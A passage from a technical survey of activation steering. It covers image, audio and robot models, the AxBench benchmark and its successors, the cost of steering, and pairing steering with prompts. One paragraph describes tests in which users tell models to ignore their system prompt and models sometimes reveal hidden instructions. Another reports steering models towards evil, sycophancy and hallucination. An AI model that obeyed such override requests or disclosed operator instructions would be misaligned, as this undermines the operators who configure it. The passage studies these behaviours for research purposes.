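*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses features to keep a chosen style out of generated images. It finds the features that are active mainly for that style and multiplies their activity by a negative number whenever it is above average. Cywiński and Deja tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 50 styles and 20 objects. When a prompt asked for a blocked style, a classifier failed to recognise that style in 97% of the images. It still recognised 99% of the other styles and 98% of the objects.

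The average of these three scores was 97.9%, compared with 91.2% for the best of nine other methods, most of which fine-tune the model. For blocking objects, the average was only 83.7%, compared with 94.3% for SalUn, a fine-tuning method. But steering held up much better when Cywiński and Deja searched for prompts that would bring the blocked content back. It slowed generation by 10% and was less accurate on concepts that weren't in the autoencoder's training data.

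*Concept Steerers* (2025) applies the autoencoder to the prompt embeddings, so one autoencoder can work with every generator that uses the same text encoder. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that this leaves the deeper layers vulnerable to adversarial prompts. It also argues that SAeUron may spread a single concept over several features, so that removing the concept takes more work.

### Prompts, guidance and "no elephant"

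Most people control image generators with prompts, which the software usually strengthens by a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_c$, and another with an empty prompt, $v_\varnothing$. As *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) writes it, the program then uses

$$v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

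With $w$ above 1, the formula exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. It resembles adding a steering vector, but the difference is between two outputs and is recomputed at every step. This makes it closer to DExperts, which adds the difference between two models' logits.

Guidance can also weaken steering. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature during both predictions, with and without the prompt, makes its effects inhibit each other. If the feature shifts each prediction by $s$, the shift cancels out of the difference between them, so the result moves by only $s$, while guidance multiplies the prompt's effect by $w$. They therefore add the feature during the prediction with the prompt and subtract it during the one without, which moves the result by $(2w-1)s$, or $9s$ when $w$ is 5.

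Prompts often fail to keep things out of an image. A request for dinner with "no pink elephant" still contains the words "pink elephant", and image generators often draw one. Some programs therefore offer a negative prompt, which typically replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that guidance pushes the image away from the elephant. Rodríguez and colleagues found that SDXL tended to produce unwanted things even with a negative prompt.

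They fitted maps from captions that mention a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla to the same captions without the animal. They then gave the image generators captions saying that the animal was absent. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 1, the elephant gradually disappeared. Inference-time intervention removed the animals only at strengths that also destroyed the rest of the picture. However, each concept needs its own map, fitted in advance, whereas a negative prompt can use any words without this preparation.

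*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the most direct comparison of steering with prompts. The researchers tried to change one detail in each of 1,000 images, for example by making a dress red. They compared three methods: rewriting the prompt, adding the difference between the activations of the original and rewritten prompts, and adding a single SAE feature. They used an image-text model to measure how much better the chosen region matched the request, and a second measure for how much the rest of the picture changed. The table gives both measures, multiplied by 1,000, for two generators. The SAE row uses the autoencoder that produced the largest requested change.

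| Method | SANA-Sprint: requested change | SANA-Sprint: change elsewhere | Nitro-1-PixArt: requested change | Nitro-1-PixArt: change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| Activation difference | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| Single SAE feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54.3 |

Prompting made the change about as well as steering or better, but it altered far more of the picture. This is partly because Xu and colleagues confined the steering to the chosen region, while a prompt affects the whole image. They also picked the best steering strength for each image and used the same image-text model to choose the features and score the results, so the table probably overstates somewhat how well steering works. Being able to confine a change to one region is still an advantage.

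### Video, speech and music

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to improve video quality rather than to add a concept. It examines a few positions in the activations where the values are extremely large. These values are largest in the first frame and recur at the edges of frames. Rescaling them during the early generation steps made videos look better and stay more consistent over time in several models, with almost no extra computation.

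Speech researchers mostly use familiar contrasts. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) makes emotion vectors from pairs of neutral and emotional recordings, without training. *EmoShift* (2026) trains its emotion vectors and adds them at the output end of the speech model. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) compares accented with neutral speech and steers one layer to remove the accent while keeping the speaker's timbre. This is a demanding test of whether a vector can capture accent alone, since accent and timbre come from the same voice.

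*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) tested contrastive activation addition on four musical concepts in three audio generators. Steering a few selected layers worked better than steering all of them. Steering only the other layers worked badly and sometimes weakened the intended concept, as with female vocals in the generator ACE-Step. Because music changes over time, *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) varies the steering strength during a piece and applies several directions together or in turn.

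### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", and produces movements. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) switched on neurons associated with words like "up" and "slow", which changed how high or fast simulated and real robot arms moved. The paper suggests that this may work better than changing the prompt.

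A fixed steering strength is poorly suited to a moving robot because the right strength depends on the arm's current position. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses feedback to adjust the strength. Its best controller, trained by reinforcement learning, increased task success to 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed.

Other researchers steer robot models towards success. *SteerAct* (2026) uses a robot's own trials, labelled by outcome, to decide how to change the activations. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers the part of the model that produces movements, whereas earlier studies concentrated on the part that processes images and language.

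*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tests steering on robots that follow directions. The researchers used simulated data to make a vector that pushes the model to reason before it acts. In about 40 real-world trials, an operator waited until the robot had committed to a wrong choice or was stuck in a loop, then added the vector at the first token of the next decision. The robot recovered from 59.3% of these failures, which would fit 16 out of 27. The sample is small, and the method needs a person to notice the failure. But the vector's direction clearly matters, since in a separate comparison random vectors worked at most 3% of the time, while the researchers' vector worked 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting.

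### What carries over from language models

Steering with difference of means, features or single neurons works in all these kinds of model. As in text models, the choice of layer matters in music models, and vectors pick up unwanted associations in images of faces. The link between steering and fine-tuning may also carry over. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* argues this for image generators by comparing models tuned with reinforcement learning to steered copies of the original models.

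Other findings are harder to transfer. Ye and colleagues got their best vectors from the token just before a behaviour begins, but a diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, so it has no obvious equivalent of that token. Hewitt's counterexamples also come from language models. Kwon and colleagues found vectors in image models that add and scale neatly, but they were looking for useful edits and not for exceptions, so a search like Hewitt's might well find strange vectors in an image generator too.

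## Benchmarks that score steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench to test whether steering a model to mention a concept, such as baseball, works better than asking it to in a prompt. The benchmark applies prompting, fine-tuning and steering to the same concepts and scores them in the same way. Researchers were still testing new methods on it in October 2026.

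### How AxBench scores a reply

AxBench steers two small chat models that Google released in 2024, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, it uses 500 concepts drawn from a public list of automatically generated labels for SAE features. A typical concept is "phrases indicating time indicators or duration".

A method can learn from 144 examples per concept. Half are replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half are Gemma's ordinary replies to other instructions. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini instead writes an instruction to include the concept, and the program puts it before the user's request.

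The researchers then tested each method on ten new instructions per concept, with responses of up to 128 tokens. They ran the steering methods at 14 strengths, picked the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

A language model acts as the judge. It gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brings in the concept ($C$), how well it answers the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

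$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. It also runs from 0 to 2, but one low score pulls it down sharply. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its tests on AxBench. The user asks how to take care of a wooden table, and the concept is "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". A steered reply numbered its steps and recommended oiling the table every 3–6 months. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A prompted reply, which made only a passing comparison to "a number's precise digits", scored 0, 2 and 1. The ordinary average of those scores is 1, but the overall score is 0 because any zero makes the harmonic mean zero.

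### Prompting came first

The table gives each method's steering score, averaged over the four settings. It also gives results from AxBench's other test, concept detection, where a method must distinguish passages that contain a concept from those that don't. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
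| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained at one fixed strength | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting clearly won, and the simplest steering vectors did very badly. Results also varied by concept in ways the averages don't show. Difference of means beat the SAE feature on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

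AxBench counts LoReFT, the runner-up, as fine-tuning, but LoReFT doesn't modify the model's weights. It learns a small change to the activations of the prompt's tokens, and the change depends on those activations. This makes it more flexible than adding a fixed vector.

### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

Difference of means scored highest at detection, though its lead over the linear classifier and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. At steering, it scored about a quarter as high as prompting, and the classifier's direction scored even lower.

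A detector can use anything that tends to accompany the concept, but a steering vector has to change something that the later layers use to generate text. A program that only counted the words in each passage, with no access to Gemma's activations, scored 0.914 on detection. The emoji vectors of Ye and colleagues showed that a signal that something has already appeared in the text may do little to produce more of it.

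A comparison in AxBench supports this. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

### ReFT-r1: one vector for both jobs

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to learn a single vector $w$ that can both detect a concept and steer towards it. During training, the program first computes a detection score for each token $i$ in an example:

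$$a_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w)$$

It averages the $k$ highest scores, multiplies $w$ by that average, and adds the result to the activation of every token:

$$h'_i = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

Gradient descent then adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \mu \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is a reply that contains the concept, and the probabilities come from the steered model. The first term rewards a vector that makes such replies more likely. The second, weighted by $\mu$, pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero, so that the detector responds to a few tokens and ignores the rest. After training, an engineer uses $w$ like any other steering vector, with a strength of their choice.

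On the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10, close to prompting's 0.698. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored only 0.630 at its best layer, while prompting rose to 1.075.

For every steering method, the instruction-following score fell as the steering strength increased. The concept score kept rising with steering in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text had begun to break down. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given level of instruction-following.

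### RePS: learning from preferences

Some of the low scores came from how the vectors were trained. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained the plain vector method that came last on AxBench. They still steered by adding one vector, but they used random strengths during training instead of a fixed one and searched more widely for good settings. The score rose from 0.072 to 0.663 on the 2B model at layer 10, and from 0.024 to 0.788 on the 9B model at layer 20.

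They then changed the training goal. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), uses two replies to the same instruction, $y^c$ with the concept and $y$ without it. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives a reply. With the vector added, training tries to increase

$$\beta\,\ell(y^c) - \ell(y)$$

When the vector's direction is removed from the activations, training aims to increase the same expression with the two replies swapped. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1, and grows when the unsteered model gives the preferred reply a much lower probability than the other.

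An earlier preference method by Cao and co-authors penalises a vector for moving the model far from its original predictions. It scored only about 0.2 on AxBench. The RePS researchers think the score is low because steering often aims to produce text the original model would almost never write, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

The table compares prompting with single vectors trained in the two ways.

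| Model and layer | Prompting | Vector trained on replies with the concept | Vector trained with RePS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

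RePS beat prompting in one setting, on the smallest model. Its advantage over ordinary training was also small on the two largest models.

The same vectors can suppress a concept if their strength is negative. Prompting again worked better, as long as nobody tried to override it. Wu and colleagues then tested 20 simple rules in conversations where the user told the model to ignore its system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. On Gemma 3 27B, the suppression score was 0.73 for the RePS vector, 0.28 for an instruction in the system prompt, and 0.14 for the same instruction placed after the user's message. The larger models were more likely to drop their instructions when the user told them to, probably because they are better at doing what the user asks.

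The choice of layer still mattered. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector scored 0.95 at layer 20 but 0.52 at layer 31, slightly below the system prompt's 0.56.

Another test filled the conversation with examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector enforced the rule much more reliably than an instruction at the start, and about as reliably as one placed after the user's message. With the later placement, however, the model sometimes revealed the instruction. This is the strongest argument for steering in any of these benchmarks, because a user who can only send text can't remove a vector.

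### HyperSteer: vectors from a description

A steering vector trained for one concept doesn't work for another, whereas a prompt can name any concept. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap by training a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. They used up to 16,000 descriptions from AxBench. The best version also takes Gemma's activations on the user's request as input, so the vector for a given concept changes with the request.

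On concepts it was trained on, it scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model, just above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. On new concepts it scored 0.608 and 0.934, below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091. These scores were still higher than ReFT-r1's on concepts ReFT-r1 was trained on.

When the network that generates the steering vectors was not given the user's request, scores on new concepts fell substantially, to 0.373 and 0.633. Training on more concepts also helped, though each further gain of the same size required several times as many concepts. The network has 2.6 billion parameters for the smaller Gemma model and 9.2 billion for the larger, about as many as the model it steers.

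### Did AxBench underrate sparse autoencoders?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the labels on the features were poor. They instead took labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags that were rare and features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

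They then steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping these features. On several forums, the overall scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but SAEs were still not fully competitive with prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark instead of training LoRA on the new topics. Those topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. But easier topics can't fully explain the features' results. On the concept score alone, the features nearly matched prompting, while randomly chosen features with their original labels scored far lower.

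More surprisingly, the results were almost as good without the check on each feature's effect on the output. Unlike in AxBench, whether a feature responded to a topic predicted fairly well whether it could steer the output towards that topic. One reason may be that the tags describe the topic of a whole post, while many of the automatic labels describe single words.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products. They call it an exercise in "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, where researchers can use it to test whether a feature's label is right.

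### FLAS: moving activations in several steps

In May 2026, Jin and colleagues published FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which beat prompting on concepts it hadn't seen in training. Like HyperSteer, it works from a written description. It moves each token's activation in a series of short steps, computing a new direction before each one, rather than adding a single vector.

For each token, the process at the chosen layer goes like this:

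1. A frozen copy of Gemma's first two layers turns the description of the concept, $c$, into activations. This happens once per concept.
2. A small trained network takes the token's current activation $h_k$, the description and the time $t_k$, which records how far along the path the activation is. It also looks at earlier tokens. Its output is a velocity, $v(h_k, t_k, c)$, which gives a direction and a speed.
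3. The program moves the activation a short way at that velocity:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v(h_k, t_k, c)$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new position until it has taken $N$ steps, then passes the result to the next layer.

The total time $T$ acts as the steering strength. In the main tests, $T$ was 2 and $N$ was 3, so each step moved the activation by two thirds of the velocity. Suppose the three velocities are (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3). The steps are then (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which move the activation by (3, 3) in total. Using the first velocity for all three steps would have moved it by (6, 0). If the velocity never changed, FLAS would reduce to an ordinary steering vector with strength $T$.

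Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, using only replies that contain the concept. They varied $T$ during training so that users could adjust it later, and penalized moving in similar directions for different concepts.

| Model and concepts | Prompting | HyperSteer | FLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, seen in training | 0.731 | 0.742 | 1.025 |
| Gemma 2 2B, new | 0.762 | 0.608 | 1.015 |
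| Gemma 2 9B, seen in training | 1.075 | 1.091 | 1.185 |
| Gemma 2 9B, new | 1.091 | 0.934 | 1.113 |

The result on the 2B model is convincing because FLAS used the same $T$ for every concept and its lead of 0.253 on new concepts is far larger than the likely sampling error. On the 9B model, the lead is only 0.022. This is smaller than the 0.038 by which Jin and colleagues found that the choice of the 100 test concepts could easily shift the average on the 2B model.

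The prompting scores also come from earlier papers. Jin and colleagues had to draw their own set of new concepts because the list used in the HyperSteer tests wasn't public, and they allowed replies of 256 tokens where AxBench allowed 128. These differences could easily account for a gap of 0.022, so the result on the 9B model is best treated as a tie.

FLAS is also much larger than a single steering vector. Its network, which amounts to an extra transformer layer, has 97.6 million trained parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model. A steering vector for the 2B model has about two thousand numbers. But one FLAS network can be used for any concept a user can describe, and separate vectors for the 16,000 training concepts would total more than 30 million numbers.

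When FLAS took one step instead of three, its score on the 2B model fell from 1.015 to 0.837, which is still above prompting. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from adapting the steering to the concept and the text, and the rest from letting the path bend. The result also depended on the amount of training data. FLAS scored below prompting with about 1,900 training concepts and above it with about 5,500.

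### Later entries

Single vectors have also improved. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained each vector together with its strength and added it only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The vector can then affect the reply only through what attention carries forward from those four tokens. This method scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.698 for prompting, but only 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored 1.075. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, tested on 100 concepts, it scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060. Adding the same kind of vector to every token scored only 0.982 in the Qwen test.

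Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) report that MetaSteer beat prompting on AxBench with all six models they tried, including both Gemmas. The method trains low-rank changes to the attention weights, so it is closer to LoRA than to steering.

MetaSteer's totals also aren't directly comparable with the others. They match the harmonic mean of the average scores, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages. If one reply scores 2, 2 and 2, and another scores 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two measures, AxBench's method gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging first gives 1, 2 and 2, and a total of 1.5. This difference probably explains much of why prompting on Gemma 2 2B scores 1.05 in the MetaSteer results and about 0.7 in the original ones. The comparison between MetaSteer and prompting is still valid, because Jafari and colleagues scored both in the same way.

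Leaving out low-quality replies can distort a comparison too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested several methods on 50 AxBench concepts with different quality minimums. For one method, based on principal components, raising the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 increased the apparent gain over the unsteered model from 96% to 119%, because the stricter rule removed concepts that the method handled poorly. At a minimum of 1.7, no concept remained on which every method qualified.

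### One judge and one list of concepts

Most of these results depend on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training replies and the prompts for the prompting baseline, and also judged the outputs. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that plainly fitted the topic but received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher marks than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured any method.

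The judge can also score a nonsensical reply above a sensible one. In one of the FLAS examples, the user asks why stars are hard to see from a city, and the concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The steered reply cites a US government agency as saying that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky, and mentions "$1,200 in damages to the environment". It scored 1.2, while the prompted reply, a broadly sensible explanation of light pollution with no figures, scored 0. This is correct under AxBench's rules because the prompted reply left out the concept, but few users would prefer the steered reply.

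None of the three marks directly measures whether an answer is right. Bao and colleagues applied the vectors that scored 0.982 on Qwen2.5-32B while the model solved arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 7%. When they used prompts for the same concepts instead, its accuracy was 93%.

The concepts in AxBench are also narrow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. AxBench therefore provides good evidence about whether a method can make a model mention time or numbers, but little about whether it can make the model more honest or less flattering. The new concepts in the HyperSteer and FLAS tests come from the same kind of list, so success on them doesn't show that either method would work for a different kind of request.

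In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested broader categories, such as animals and countries. A vector for "animals" might produce only dogs, so their benchmark measures both how much of a category a method covers and whether it stays within that category. They describe a category as a region of activation space, draw many points from it, and move the model's activations part of the way towards each point.

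One comparison covered ten methods, six categories and four models, and no method consistently beat prompting. Regions centred on a category's average activation worked better than single directions, and most of the advantage came from the average rather than the directions around it.

### Does prompting pull ahead in larger models?

Prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B, 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.55 on Gemma 3 27B. The 2B model lost points mainly because it often left out the concept. In the MetaSteer tests, its prompted replies averaged 1.77 out of 2 for answering the instruction but only 0.74 for including the concept. The concept score rose to 1.03 on the 9B model. Steering may therefore do well against prompting on the 2B model partly because that model follows prompts poorly.

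The same pattern appears in the comparisons with steering. FLAS's lead on new concepts shrank from 0.253 on the 2B model to 0.022 on the 9B model. The best RePS vector scored 0.058 above prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model but 0.278 below it on Gemma 3 27B. The two RePS results differ in more than model size, because the Gemma 3 tests also used a newer model family, fewer concepts and replies of up to 768 tokens. Longer replies may have raised the scores by letting the model finish its answer.

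The Qwen result points the other way, since a single vector narrowly beat prompting on a model with 32 billion parameters. But prompting scored no higher on that model than on Gemma 2 9B, so prompting may have been an unusually weak baseline there. All of these models are far behind the best systems of late 2026, and AxBench tests whether a model follows a written request, which chat models learn to do in training. If prompting keeps improving as models do, steering will have to outperform it on tasks where a written request isn't enough, such as keeping a model to a rule that the user is trying to make it break.

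## Studies of what steering costs and when to combine it with prompts or training

A hotel that wants a more cheerful assistant has to consider factors that AxBench doesn't measure, such as how many examples it must collect, how much slower the replies will be, and how easily it can reverse the change later. It can also combine methods by using a steering vector alongside a prompt or during training.

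### Eight criteria for choosing a method

Ostermann and colleagues compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria:

- Reliability: the behaviour stays stable across repeated trials and similar inputs.
- Generalisation: the change carries over to situations that the examples didn't cover.
- Specificity: the rest of the model's behaviour stays as it was.
- Compute efficiency: the method takes little computing to set up and run.
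- Data efficiency: it works with few or noisy examples.
- Composability: several changes can be combined without interfering.
- Usability: people can apply and evaluate it easily.
- Reversibility: they can undo or adjust it without lasting effects.

Ostermann and colleagues give each method a plus, a minus, or a zero for mixed evidence. Steering does well on specificity and reversibility. Difference of means also gets a plus for needing little data and compute, while trained vectors get mixed marks and sparse autoencoders do badly. They call these marks, which they based on other people's papers, "indicative rather than definitive".

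They advise fine-tuning when a change should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting when trying things out, and steering when a change is temporary or depends on the situation. The table below combines some of their criteria with practical questions and measured drawbacks. The training time for LoRA comes from *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of ways to protect models during fine-tuning.

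| | Prompting | Fixed steering vector | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Text only | Activations while the model runs | Weights | Weights |
| Examples | None or a few | Often about 100 pairs, sometimes far fewer | Usually more | Usually the most |
| Training cost | None | Seconds to minutes for an average | About 15 minutes on one chip for 4,681 examples | Highest |
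| Added cost per token | Attention to the extra text | About 1% or less | None once merged into the weights | None |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Set the strength to zero | Remove the added matrices | Restore a saved copy |
| Fineness of control | Depends on wording | A continuous dial with a limited useful range | Possible by scaling the added matrices | Mostly fixed by training |
| New knowledge | Whatever fits in the text | Probably very little | Possible | Possible |

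The last row is the least certain because Ostermann and colleagues don't include knowledge among their criteria and AxBench doesn't test it. But a fixed vector pushes the model the same way whatever a guest asks, so it is a poor place to store a list of room prices. The 2022 vectors that reproduced whole sentences could each hold a short text, but the model then wrote that text every time.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its full effect each method keeps when given fewer examples. Difference of means kept a relatively large share with only a few examples, while LoRA, ReFT-r1 and FLAS needed more. This advantage is limited because the full effect of difference of means is small. With all the data, it raised the concept score of Gemma 2 2B by 0.31 out of 2, compared with 1.08 for LoRA.

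### What a vector costs to run

Adding a vector takes almost no arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion operations for each token, and adding a vector at one layer takes 8,192 more. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 140 trillion operations before the reply begins. A service that puts the same prompt before every conversation can store the results and reuse them, but it needs memory to hold them, and every new token still has to attend to them.

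In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) timed steering on Llama 3.3 70B, spread over four H100 chips. The unsteered model took 60.88 milliseconds per token. Every steered version was within about 1% of that and used 0.3 GB more memory. But they ran one conversation at a time, and a commercial service handles many at once.

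Even that 1% may have little to do with the arithmetic. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* multiplies a robot model's activations by a matrix, yet it was no slower than adding a vector. The delay came from the software hook, the code that interrupts the model to change its activations. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers an image-and-text model with a sparse autoencoder, reported that the time for ten questions rose from 839 to 847 milliseconds, which is less than the variation between rounds. But the autoencoder used another 0.5 GiB of memory.

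More elaborate steering slows the model down. Jin and colleagues found that HyperSteer more than triples the time to process the user's request, because a second network must process it too, but adds no time per token after that. FLAS runs its network on every token, so it adds time throughout the reply.

Large models are also harder to steer because they don't fit on one chip, and the software may split each layer's work among several. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that can record and steer activations across these chips. With Llama 3.1 70B on four workstation chips, it generated about 20 tokens a second while recording every layer. The reported 41-fold speed-up is for recording activations, not steering. The paper's figures may be unreliable, because one caption still has a reminder to replace dummy values,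 and one table lists results for layers 35 and 62 of an 8-billion-parameter model that has 32 layers. The timings by Herbster and colleagues are better evidence that steering a 70B model takes little extra time.

Finding a good steering strength can take more computation than making or running the vector. According to Bao and colleagues, the usual search involves generating hundreds of steered replies for every vector, and the best strength for one vector may not suit another. Their method learns the strength along with the vector, replacing this search with a single round of tuning for each layer.

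### Adding a vector to a prompt

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested combining steering with prompting on a practical task, summarising text. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to change the summaries' topic, sentiment, reading level or toxicity with difference-of-means vectors, each made from 100 contrasting pairs.

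Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it gave weaker control over small models than steering did. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model summarized news articles, the average sentiment of its summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. Steering with a neutral prompt raised the average to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2.

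Steering strengths above 2 badly damaged the summaries. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the requested mood, then repeated the same words. The invented facts are arguably the more serious problem, because readers may believe a fluent but false summary, whereas they can see that a repetitive one is broken.

Combining steering vectors with prompts gave the best balance between control and text quality. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point in either direction. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough, well below the level at which summaries became badly degraded. But the combination also made one model write toxic summaries at moderate strengths, which neither method did alone.

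Larger models tolerated strong steering vectors better. They also followed prompts better, as on AxBench, and in those models steering and prompting gave about equal control.

### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

A prompt affects some tokens much more than others, and *Steer Like the LLM* tries to copy that pattern. Its method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a direction $z$ and a small function that decides how strongly to push each token:

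$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

Training sets the list $w$ and the number $b$, and the engineer sets the overall strength $\alpha$. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 for one token and −2 for the next, the first gets a push of $3\alpha z$ and the second gets none.

To train it, the researchers prompt the model to show a behaviour and keep the replies that a judge finds successful and coherent. They run the model on each reply twice, with and without the prompt, and record the activations. They then adjust $z$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered activations without the prompt match the ones with it. Because they discard failed replies, the steered model can in principle do better than the prompted one.

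The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly three models expressed evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). The researchers adjusted each steering method until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
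| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate the prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at every layer slightly beat prompting on the two Llama models and clearly beat it on Qwen. Fixed vectors trained on the same goal and added at every layer did nearly as well as PSR. Varying the steering from token to token helps a lot at a single layer but much less at all layers, possibly because later layers redistribute uniform steering to the appropriate tokens.

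PSR was less successful with formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections, and usually did no better on them than prompting. Combining a one-layer version with the written instruction raised the share of instructions followed from 62% to 86% on Mistral 7B, and from 86% to 93% on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral and hardly at all on Gemma.

PSR also beat prompting on AxBench, but Yang and colleagues tested it on a wider range of side effects, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The every-layer version raised Gemma 2 9B's concept score by 1.30 out of 2, more than prompting did, but also caused more damage elsewhere. On both Gemma models they tested, every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had worse side effects. The comparison depends partly on weighting 11 kinds of damage equally,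 whereas some users, such as a hotel, might care much more about false answers than about algebra.

Conversely, Akar (2026) found in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that added text can reproduce a vector's effect, almost completely for answering in German but less completely for another behaviour.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a way to make a steering vector from nothing more than a description of a character trait. They called the results persona vectors. The process is almost entirely automatic:

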